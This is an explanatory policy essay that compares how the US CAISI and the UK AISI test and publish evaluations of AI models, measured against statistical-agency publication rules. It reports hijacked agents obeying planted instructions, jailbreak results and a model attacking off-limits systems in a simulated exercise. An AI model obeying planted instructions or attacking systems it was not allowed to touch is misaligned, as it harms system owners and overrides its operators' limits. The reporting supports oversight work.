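| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

DeepSeek was far behind in cyber tasks, but its V3.1 model beat Opus 4 on three of the eight benchmarks and beat gpt-oss, the American open-weight model, on six. On MMLU-Pro it scored about one point below the best American model. Lutnick's conclusion about "foreign AI" also went beyond the evidence, because the centre had tested models from only one foreign company.

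Statistical agencies try to prevent this mixture. Directive 3 requires other officials to wait before commenting so that the statisticians' account comes first. In September 2025, the political account came first and was published under NIST's name. Lutnick or his staff must also have known something about the results before publication to prepare his statement.

NIST's later evaluations, published in December 2025, May 2026 and July 2026, carried no statement from the secretary. Lutnick commented on the July assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in a separate post of his own, writing that it "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models". Keeping his comments out of the releases is much closer to statistical practice, although no rule requires him or the centre to continue doing so.

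### DeepSeek V4 and the eight-month gap

The second DeepSeek report came out on 1 May 2026 and covered one new model, V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) tested the model's capability and cost but published no results on security or censorship. The report's main finding was that V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier.

To get that figure, the centre had to combine 16 benchmarks of different difficulty into one score for each model. It borrowed a method from school examinations, item response theory, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. Here the models are the students. On the scale that the centre used, the formula is roughly:

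chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400))

V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task of difficulty 800, V4 would therefore succeed half the time, Opus 4.6 about 76 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent. V4 was closest in ability to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own tests had put V4 level with American models that were only two months old. Both comparisons could be honest, because the answer depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and one of the two science tests. It lost badly on three others:

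- abstract reasoning (46 per cent against 63)
- PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language (44 against 60)
- a set of hacking exercises (32 against 46)

The centre weighted its five subject areas equally, so the three mathematics tests together counted as much as abstract reasoning.

The centre stated that it had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance and had not picked them for their results. Committing in advance is the right safeguard, but the centre gave this assurance alongside the results, so readers have to take its word for it. A list published before the tests would have let them check. Several of the benchmarks had appeared in the centre's earlier reports, which lends the claim some support, but the three on which V4 did worst compared with Opus 4.6 were all missing from the December table.

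The cost result went against the administration's message. Seven months earlier, Lutnick's department had listed cost among DeepSeek's weaknesses. The centre compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found of similar ability and price. V4 was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks that the centre could compare, with costs ranging from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher.

The May report also described the hardware, the settings, the software that let the model use tools, and the limits on how much text each model could process. To check that it was running V4 properly, the centre first repeated one of DeepSeek's published science results. An outside laboratory could use this information to repeat the public tests, but not PortBench.

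### Results that favoured Chinese models

The centre has published a good deal of findings favourable to Chinese models, which a politically slanted tester would probably have left out. In its December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, the centre found that the model was heavily censored in Chinese, agreeing with about 26 per cent of Communist Party talking points. But the figure was 7 per cent in English, and the model was barely censored in Spanish or Arabic. The centre also reported that few people had downloaded the model, which did not support the claim that Chinese models were spreading dangerously.

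The clearest example is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model from another Chinese developer. It called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of an American model from six months earlier. The centre tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks and chose the best for each situation, but none of them hijacked the model. However, the centre needed fewer attempts to find a new attack that worked than it did against closed American models.

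The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most plainly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, but it never refused when the centre gave it ten tasks that involved building exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). It answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, but fewer than other Chinese models.

The testers also tried to get good scores out of the model. In the mathematics tests they used a prompt that Z.ai recommended, and scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. They printed the developer's claims beside their findings and explained where they disagreed. These steps are better evidence of fairness than a general promise to be objective.

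### The critics' case

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the software developer Hartford called the September 2025 evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". He makes AI models without the usual restrictions, so he has an interest in how people see open-weight models. He accepted some of the main results, including that DeepSeek's models were easier to jailbreak and sometimes echoed the Chinese government's views, but he objected to what the centre compared and what it implied.

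Some of his objections are mistaken. He wrote that the centre had compared DeepSeek with no other open models, but the comparison included gpt-oss, which is open. He also argued against the idea that DeepSeek's weights contained spyware, a claim the press release did not make. The hijacked agents stole passwords only in a simulation, after the testers had planted malicious instructions.

He argued more convincingly that the report blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's service, which sends data to servers in China, and running the model's weights on one's own computer. The centre addressed this difference in its GLM-5.2 report. It downloaded the weights, ran them on its own cloud servers, and cautioned that tests through a company's service might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

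Hartford also suspected that the results reflected the difference between open and closed models more than the difference between Chinese and American ones. The GLM-5.2 report doesn't rule this out. In the safeguard tests, the centre ran closed American models with the extra filters their developers provide to the public, and ran the Chinese models without added filters. This is realistic, since people who host a model themselves have no company filtering it. But it makes it hard to tell whether the gap comes from the developer's nationality or from the decision to release the weights. Testing an American open-weight model the same way would help to answer that.

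He also objected that the centre looked for Chinese political bias but not American bias. The test can show whether a model repeats the Communist Party's claims but not whether American models are neutral, and a buyer in a third country might want to know both.

His complaint about secret benchmarks is the hardest to resolve. If the questions become public, developers can train on them, by accident or on purpose, and scores rise without real improvement. Private tests therefore measure some abilities better, but nobody outside the centre can repeat them. A statistical agency that collects confidential survey answers has a similar problem, but its readers rely on the rules that govern the people who can see the data, and the centre's rules are far weaker.

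### What outsiders could confirm

Outside evidence supports several of the findings, though it usually comes from different tests. Webster's *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek* presents a set of politically sensitive prompts and examines how often DeepSeek-R1 refused them. This supports the general finding of censorship, but it doesn't confirm the centre's ratio of four to one, which concerns repeating propaganda rather than refusing questions.

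The evidence for GLM-5.2's position among open-weight models is stronger. In a test by the company Graphistry, described in eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 problems, more than any other open-weight model. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* also ranked it as the top open model.

The size of the gap with American models is less certain. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), the companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 about level with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities. The centre found it well behind. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of building exploits, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent. These results can both be right, because finding a flaw is a different task from building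 a working attack on it. Graphistry's best result with a Claude model, 35 out of 59, also depended on special software around the model, so the companies were partly comparing tools rather than models.

Other governments have begun to test the same models. UK AISI ran its own cyber tests on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on 30 October 2026. 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) that the model's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's. Because the weights are open, governments can run these tests without the developer's permission.

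In its July report, the centre gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9. Fifteen days after finishing that report, it published a joint assessment with AISI that gave the model 24 per cent on the same benchmark. A new run or a different setup could easily explain the difference, but the joint assessment doesn't mention the earlier score. NIST also marks four of its evaluation pages as updated after release, without noting what changed. Under Directive 3, a statistical agency would have to explain any change outside its regular revisions.

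### What the centre published and about whom

The joint assessment tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released a week earlier. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) called the results preliminary and based them on only a few tests. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. It never ran code of its choice on the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 tasks on average.

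NIST keeps a list of the centre's news, which includes a later item on GLM-5.3. The list isn't complete, since it lacks the evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking. Together with NIST's other pages, it gives this record of publications that tested particular models:

| Published | Model tested | Developer's country |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | A model before its release, with AISI | United States |
| Early 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | United States |
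| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | China |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | China |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | China |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3, with AISI | China |
| After 14 August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | China |

The early 2025 entry was a study of agent hijacking, in which CAISI described attacks on agents that ran on Anthropic's model. The centre was therefore once able to publish a security test of a named American product.

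All six evaluations since September 2025 were of Chinese models. Three of them came before the reported instruction of June 2026, so the instruction can't have started the pattern. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 is the likelier cause. According to NIST's summary of the plan, the centre is to assess both American and foreign systems, but the summary mentions publishing evaluations only for frontier models from China. The centre is also to "collaborate with leading American AI developers". This selection was open government policy and didn't require anyone to withhold a report.

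The centre also had practical reasons to favour Chinese models, though these can't be the whole explanation. Most of those on the list are open-weight, so the centre could test them without anyone's consent. Warnings about them are also useful because no company can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. But OpenAI's gpt-oss was open-weight too and appeared only as a comparison, while the centre assessed Kimi K3 before its weights were public. The centre also had enough access to American models to run some with their outer safeguards switched off, which probably required help that their developers could withdraw.

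### How accurate reports can mislead as a set

Suppose a centre tests ten American and ten Chinese models and finds serious flaws in four of the American models and six of the Chinese. It then publishes reports only on the Chinese models. Readers will learn of six flawed Chinese models and no flawed American ones. Rechecking the scores would not reveal the problem, because every published report is accurate.

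Readers can't correct for this by treating the absence of a report as bad news, as they could with India's missing jobs survey, because the centre never promised any reports on American models.

The real reports are less one-sided than those in the example because they include American scores. The GLM-5.2 report gives results for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on every capability benchmark. But it uses them as a standard for judging the Chinese model, which changes what a score seems to mean. In that report, Mythos Preview's 57.2 per cent on ExploitBench looks like proof of an American lead. In a report about Mythos Preview, the same score would be a warning that the model could build far more powerful attacks than GLM-5.2, and readers would want to know how well its safeguards worked.

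In his letter asking the White House to let the centre publish, Budd praised the centre for showing "the relative capability of leading Chinese AI models compared to U.S. offerings". That comparison is more useful to a buyer choosing between an American and a Chinese model than to one choosing between two American models.

A statistical agency would face the same criticism if it published accurate unemployment rates only for regions that the opposition governed. Agencies avoid this by deciding which regions to cover before they know the results, and then publishing all the results. Under an equivalent rule, a government body would choose which AI models to test by their capability or number of users, regardless of their country of origin.

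## Britain: the AI Security Institute inside a ministry

Britain's AISI still publishes tests of American models, including unflattering results, although it has no more legal protection than the American centre. Until July 2026 it was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The department's statisticians answered to the same minister but worked under detailed rules on publication, so comparing the two groups shows which of those rules the AI testers lacked.

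Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the institute in November 2023, around the time of its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The founding document, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was a policy paper that ministers presented to Parliament, so a later government could change the institute without a vote. The institute has several times the staff and budget of its American counterpart.

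### A promised law that has not arrived

Labour came to power in July 2024 and promised to give the institute a legal basis. After the King's Speech that month, which set out the government's planned laws, ministers told Parliament that a law on the most powerful AI models would also put the institute "on a statutory footing" with a permanent remit.

In November the Science Secretary, Peter Kyle, told a *Financial Times* conference that the bill would make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. It would also turn the institute into an arm's-length body, outside a minister's day-to-day control, with "the independence to act fully in the interests of British citizens", according to Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*. Tech Monitor reported that he meant to present the bill in that session of Parliament. Hersey (2024), in *UK’s AI safety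 code won’t be stricter when made law*, reported that he repeated the promise of an arm's-length body to lawmakers in December.

AISI has neither the binding agreements that would protect it from developers nor the arm's-length status that would protect it from ministers. In July 2025, a minister answered a parliamentary question about statutory powers for the institute by saying that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). When the House of Lords asked about AI legislation a year later, the minister mentioned a bill on regulation for growth and praised AISI's work, but did not offer a law for the institute in her opening answer (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

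### The move to the Prime Minister's office

Within a week of that answer, Andy Burnham's new government announced that it was abolishing DSIT. The official *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026) said that other departments would take over DSIT's functions as "vital engines of growth". Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reported that a minister had told the Lords AISI would join a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

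Lionel Tarassenko, an independent peer, warned that such a reorganisation would take 12 months, long enough for about three generations of frontier models. In September, ministers admitted that parts of the old department had still not been assigned to a ministry (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*). AISI's website still described it as part of DSIT in December, probably because the footer was out of date.

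The move may give AISI's warnings more influence, because test results pass through fewer officials before reaching the Prime Minister. It also brings AISI closer to the politician with the most to lose from an embarrassing result. The same office houses a new AI Taskforce meant to unlock opportunities for growth, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). A government that wants AI companies, including American ones, to invest in Britain has a reason to avoid offending them.

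AISI's senior staff have often had policy jobs as well:

- Oliver Ilott, its founding director, became DSIT's head of AI in August 2025. His official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, lists two responsibilities: AI opportunities and AISI.
- Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, became the Prime Minister's AI adviser that same month and split her time between the two jobs, according to Markson (2025), in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*. She is now AISI's vice-chair and also advises the AI Taskforce on security (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)).
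- Henry de Zoete, director since August 2026, had spent the previous five months as DSIT's adviser on AI and investment. He had also advised Sunak on AI, according to his official biography, *Henry De Zoete*.

De Zoete once worked for a Conservative minister and for the campaign to leave the European Union (Trendall 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). He took over the institute under a Labour government, so party loyalty is an unlikely reason for his appointment. The more serious worry is that people who advise on policy also help run the tests that might show the policy to be wrong. There is no evidence that this has changed a result, but a statistical agency would normally keep these jobs apart. No law sets criteria for choosing AISI's director or grounds for dismissing one.

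### How a minister set the testing programme

Kyle renamed the institute on 14 February 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security". Ten days later he explained the change in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee (Kyle 2025). He wrote that the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other parts of his department were handling. He had also launched a team in the institute to work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI.

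The letter shows that Kyle was in charge. He wrote that he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". This was a good instruction because it applied regardless of a developer's nationality, whereas American policy required the US centre to publish evaluations of Chinese models. But AISI's even-handedness then depended on a minister's choice, which a successor could reverse with another letter.

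Elected ministers may reasonably decide which dangers a public body should study, as they do for statistics when they pay for a new survey. Kyle also did it openly and before anyone knew the results. Stopping a finished report would be very different, but a minister could do it with an internal order because no statute gives AISI's director the final say over publication. Nobody has shown that a minister has given such an order.

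### Two sets of rules in one ministry

DSIT updated its release policy for official statistics on 12 May 2026, two months before the department was abolished. The policy covers only official statistics and puts the department's Chief Statistician in charge of release arrangements. AISI presents its evaluations as research and publishes them on its own website. The 2007 Act defines official statistics largely by who produces them. A success rate from a government department could therefore arguably count as an official statistic, but in practice AISI's tests have stayed outside the system.

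| DSIT's rule for official statistics | AISI's evaluations |
|---|---|
| Calendar covering the next 12 months | No calendar |
| Exact date at least four weeks ahead, with reasons for any change | No advance date |
| Release at 9.30am | No fixed hour |
| Early access limited to 24 hours | No published limit |
| Job titles of everyone with early access | No published list |
| Complaints can go to the statistics regulator | No equivalent regulator |
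| Notes on method and quality with the first release | No binding rule, but AISI often publishes them |

DSIT's statisticians could first announce a window of one or two months for a release and confirm the exact day later. AISI works to developers' timetables. It published its evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos within a week of the company announcing that the model was too dangerous to release. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026 and published the results on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI published its own safety document for the model. Neither interval looks suspicious, but as with the American centre's reports, no publication date had been announced, so a longer delay would not have missed one.

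Publishing official statistics at a fixed hour stops a press office from quietly releasing bad news late on a Friday, and gives everyone the figures at the same time. Simultaneous release could matter for AISI too, because Google and Microsoft both have agreements with it and their share prices might react to a bad result.

AISI exists partly to give officials early warning, so restricting their access to its findings to the 24 hours before publication would defeat that purpose. A minister said in a March 2026 answer that AISI shares its insights with other departments (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Developers also learn the results early so that they can fix their models.

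Even the statisticians' own rule lets special advisers and press officers see some releases early, including any on "matters of wide public interest". Asking people to check the quality of a release before publication doesn't count as early access under the rule. If AISI adopted the same wording, it could send a developer a draft to check for errors without recording that as early access.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) already keeps much of the information it would need to publish a list of who received its reports. In its 2024 account of its methods, it described dividing its staff into groups with different access to sensitive information and keeping a list of each group's members by name. It also gave every main developer and every pre-release test a code name. A list of the job titles of people outside AISI who had received a report would reveal no secrets once the report was public.

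Anyone who thought DSIT had broken its policy could complain to the Chief Statistician, who would pass serious cases to the National Statistician and the regulator. The Chief Statistician could withdraw a person's early access, and the UK Statistics Authority could remove the figures' accreditation. Nobody has the job of handling complaints and imposing penalties like these for AI evaluations. A developer or researcher who thought AISI had suppressed a result could complain to the institute, its minister, an MP or the press.

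AISI comes closest to statistical practice in its methods, and in one respect it went further. According to the 2024 account, it approved its experiments, its scoring rules and even a draft report, with the sort of headline claims staff expected to make, before it started work on a model. Settling these in advance makes it harder to choose a flattering measure once the scores are in. But the account contains no mention of publishing the plans, so outsiders can't compare a finished report with what AISI had intended.

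DSIT's statisticians keep these duties after the department's abolition, since the duties come mostly from the national code and the 2008 Order on early access. AISI had no such duties at DSIT to carry over.

### What AISI chooses to publish

AISI's most reusable publication is Inspect, free software for writing and running tests of AI models. It handles the prompts, the tools a model may use and the marking of answers. An outside laboratory with access to the same model can therefore run a test in much the same way as AISI if the questions are also public.

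The institute also publishes a Frontier AI Trends Report. This is its closest equivalent to an official statistic, because it describes how frontier models are developing as a group and the institute could announce its publication date months ahead.

Reports on single models are a harder test of the institute's independence, because they can hurt the company that gave it access. On 28 September 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or services that the target relies on. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI gave it a cybersecurity exercise to see whether it would attack systems that were off limits. The model attacked them more often than two earlier OpenAI models did.

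Another AI model simulated the whole scenario, so no real system was attacked, and AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such behaviour. The finding therefore concerns what the model attempts without those filters, not what customers will see. It was still bad publicity for OpenAI. Yet six weeks later AISI was testing OpenAI's next model before release, so OpenAI had evidently not withdrawn access because of the report.

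### The December 2026 network test

The later test used what AISI calls a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model must attack without human help. The range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

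In its earlier ranges, AISI had planted a weakness for models to find. It put none in Zero Energy, and spent five months designing, building and securing the network. Each model started with a computer connected to the network but no login details. AISI told it only to gain administrative control of the computers in the company's research division.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
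|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A fault in the computing equipment cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Many headlines used GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest time, 5 hours 18 minutes, but its typical run took almost three times as long.

Twelve successes in a row don't prove that the model always succeeds. If its true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, then:

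chance of 12 successes in 12 runs = *p*¹²

This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.78, so the results are consistent with any true rate from roughly 78 per cent upwards. Even 78 per cent is alarming for an attack that costs less than $200.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways. The AI Security Institute had disabled their cyber safeguards, as its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states near the start. The network had automatic protection but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. One of Windows' built-in defences was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users, which left less to search but fewer ways in.

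AISI also disclosed a mistake of its own, a wrongly configured router that let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the network's outer computers. The models still had no passwords, but in effect they started as an attacker already inside the network. The test is therefore good evidence that the models can take over a well-defended network from inside, but much weaker evidence that they can get in from the internet. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

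The error weakened AISI's most striking result, and outsiders would have struggled to find it. Disclosing it is therefore better evidence of honesty than the long list of other caveats. De Zoete was less careful in his own post that day. In the text quoted by Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, he wrote that the models "blew through" the tests and did not mention the missing safeguards or the router.

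The report's web page, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), credits a team and names no individual authors. DSIT's policy would have required contact details for the analyst responsible.

Publishing this result took less courage than publishing the one in September, because OpenAI had already put both models in "Critical", its highest category of cyber risk, and AISI's test supported that rating. AISI expects to test other companies' models on the network but has given no date. Until it tests them, readers can't tell whether OpenAI's models are unusually dangerous or were just the first tested.

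### What developers see and what the public does not

AISI can't compel anyone to hand over an unreleased model. It has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and in June 2026 a minister told the Lords that it was one of only a handful of organisations to see Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Good tests need more access than an ordinary customer has. In 2024 AISI asked for a version of each model without the training to refuse dangerous requests, and for the ability to switch off other safeguards and train the model further. It also asked for the developer's own test results and regular talks with its engineers. A company could therefore punish AISI without openly refusing to take part, by supplying the model a week late or leaving out the version without safeguards. The scores would then probably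 look more reassuring.

Developers get early findings but not all of AISI's information. AISI wanted guarantees that companies would not record its test questions. It also wanted to share enough for companies to trust and act on the results without revealing its full methods. It was still working out how to tell a developer about findings that involved national security.

The 2024 account doesn't say whether a developer can ask AISI to remove material from a public report or delay it. A developer could legitimately ask to check a report for trade secrets and factual errors, or to delay it while engineers repair a dangerous flaw. Without published terms, readers can't distinguish these requests from a request to remove something embarrassing.

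AISI's work before the launch of GPT-5 in 2025 is a good example of justified secrecy. According to an article published by the think tank CEPA, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have let users get help with biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before release. The public can judge whether the testing was worthwhile from the rough number of weaknesses and the fact that they were fixed.

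### How outsiders judge the institute

The CEPA article is very favourable to AISI. It reports that AISI has tested more than 30 frontier models and found major safety gaps in every leading one. It quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, crediting AISI with "world-leading work". This praise is for AISI's work, and an institute can do excellent science even if a minister is free to stop it from publishing.

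CEPA's author holds a fellowship sponsored by Google, whose models AISI tests. She also overstates AISI's openness when she writes that it publishes its methods and findings on Inspect, which is only a tool for running tests.

Even by this friendly account, AISI can't impose decisions on companies or governments and doesn't cover every risk. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told CEPA that its success came from early political support, "freedom to operate", money and talented staff. All four depend on the government of the day, and none is guaranteed by law.

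Members of Parliament have been more critical. The House of Commons science committee has asked the government whether voluntary commitments from frontier AI companies are still enough. In July 2026, the business committee asked to meet AISI for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. It heard nothing definite until September, when AISI proposed a date on which members were away. The committee's chair complained in a letter to de Zoete that public institutions should not treat Parliament this way (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

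The committee spent two months trying to get a meeting. The delay coincided with the abolition of AISI's department and the arrival of a new director, so disorganisation is a more likely explanation than evasion. The delay still matters because no regulator examines AISI's conduct, which leaves parliamentary committees as the main public check on it.

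## Proposals for protecting AI evaluators by law or contract

No law protects the right of AISI or the American centre to publish. In 2026, members of Congress drafted bills that would give the American centre a legal basis, and a think tank proposed a public body that would assign private auditors and help pay for them. Two developers also signed contracts that let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

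### Bills to put the American centre into law

A statute would prevent an administration from closing the centre without going to Congress, but it would not by itself give the centre professional independence. Erika McEntarfer's post at the Bureau of Labor Statistics had a basis in law, and the President could still dismiss her. A statute would protect the centre's findings only if it also limited who can remove the director, stop a report, direct the tests or cut its funding.

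Three proposals have received the most attention. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) is the June text of the AI Security and Innovation Act. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) comes from Todd Young (Republican), Maria Cantwell (Democrat) and two other senators. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026) sets out a discussion draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, both members of the House. None had become law when Transformer reviewed the centre's position in July.

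| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Future of AI Innovation Act | Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage by July 2026 | House committee considered it in June | Introduced in the Senate in February | Draft, not introduced |
| Fixed term for the director | No | No, and no separate director | None reported |
| Duty to publish evaluations | No | No | None reported |
| Ban on political direction | No | No | None reported |
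| Money for the centre | $20 million a year | No amount | $100 million a year |

Under the heading "Optional publication", the House bill provides that the director "may" release any evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate". This is a small improvement, because an official who ordered the centre to stop publishing would be taking a decision that Congress had given to the director. But the Commerce Secretary appoints the director, and the bill does not limit dismissal, so a secretary could replace a director who refused such an order.

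The bill's secrecy clause could do more harm. It would bar the centre from publishing any information a company had provided unless the company consented. If the clause covers only documents, the centre could still publish its own test scores. If it also covers what testers learn from a model the company has lent them, the company could veto publication of its results. The centre doesn't have to borrow Chinese open-weight models, so their developers would have no such veto. The bill requires evaluations of both American and Chinese systems, but the public might see only the results for the Chinese ones.

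Other clauses would give the centre more influence. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process it convened on AI policy, and the director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. The executive order of June 2026 gave the centre no such role. But including the director would not stop other participants from asking for a softer report.

The $20 million would double the centre's regular budget, but it is only an authorisation, so Congress would still have to provide the money in a later spending law. Transformer reports that lawmakers wanted a figure closer to $100 million, but a House rule held them to a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The Commerce Secretary would have to report the centre's budget to Congress every year, which would make a cut visible, much as a statistical agency's separate budget request does. The section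 would expire after five years. The centre would then need a new law, which any developer or official it had annoyed could lobby against.

The Senate bill would create a standards body more than a testing body. The centre's mission would be to help companies and agencies develop voluntary good practice for assessing AI. Its 17 functions include examining the supply chain for computer chips and keeping a list of occupations that need training. It would also have to consult, at least quarterly, a consortium that includes AI developers. According to MeriTalk, a Senate committee approved a version of the bill by voice vote in 2024, so the idea has had cross-party support for some time but has not become law.

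Under the Senate bill, each company decides which of the material it supplies is confidential, and only the company and the centre may see that material. Read strictly, this would restrict the White House more firmly than any rule on early access to statistics. It would also prevent the National Security Agency from seeing the material, though the agency may need to know about a dangerous model quickly. For the public, the bill mentions only "aggregated, deidentified information", which could not include a warning about a named model.

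The Obernolte–Trahan draft is the most ambitious. FedScoop reported that it would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029. The Commerce Secretary would again appoint the director, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish reports on their models' risks and hire a private auditor licensed by the centre, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. In Transformer's assessment, the draft had almost no chance of passing in this Congress because its clause overriding state laws was too broad for most Democrats.

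The draft would also move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Department of Commerce. Some lawmakers have discussed other departments, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth and might not welcome bad news about a successful industry. The Department of Energy is one candidate, but it has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so moving the centre there would replace one conflict of interest with another.

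Transformer argues that putting the centre into law would help insulate it from political influence. The bills would help protect it from an administration that wanted to close it or rewrite its mission. But they would not stop officials from removing the director or reading the results first, and critics worried in 2026 about pressure from officials with these powers.

### A clearinghouse to choose the auditor

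Congress may also find it difficult to protect a director from dismissal. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy think tank, argues that two recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened independent federal agencies. One of them, *Slaughter*, concerned the President's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The federation therefore wants private auditors to do the testing under government oversight.

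Its main complaint about private testing today is that developers either test their own models or choose the firm that does. It proposes a federal clearinghouse with three jobs:

- accrediting auditors against minimum standards
- collecting fees from AI companies that opt in, to finance the auditing
- deciding which auditor examines which developer

The clearinghouse's third job, assigning auditors, is the most useful. Suppose five accredited auditors would catch a particular serious flaw 30, 50, 60, 70 and 90 per cent of the time. A developer that wants a clean report would hire the weakest auditor. If the clearinghouse assigns auditors at random instead, the chance of catching the flaw rises from 30 to 60 per cent, the average of the five. Random assignment also keeps the strictest auditor from losing business. The Obernolte–Trahan draft lacks this protection because each developer would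 hire its own licensed auditor.

Voluntary fees are the weak point. If a developer could withdraw after drawing either of the two strictest auditors, the average for the audits that went ahead would fall to (30 + 50 + 60) ÷ 3, or about 47 per cent. To prevent this, developers would have to commit before they knew which auditor they would get, and stay for several years.

The clearinghouse would remove the auditor's need to please its client, but it would give the government a new way to interfere. If the courts let a president dismiss the heads of independent agencies, they would probably let him dismiss the head of the clearinghouse too. The head could assign the hardest cases to the most lenient auditors, or find a reason to withdraw a critic's accreditation. The government would still have less direct control than it has over its own testing centre, because officials would not write the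 reports or decide when to release them.

The federation's second memo, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), deals with the classified tests under Executive Order 14409. It objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that the Department of Defense bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. Their contracts restrict work for other clients, so they don't depend on AI developers for money.

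The centres depend on the government. The memo presents their existing relationships with the agencies running the tests as an advantage, and they do help with speed and secrecy. But a laboratory that depends on defence contracts has a reason not to embarrass the defence establishment. The assessors would be better at finding technical errors than at resisting an official who wanted a particular answer, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. The memo acknowledges that another stage would take time and money, but says the centres already have the contracts, secure buildings and staff.

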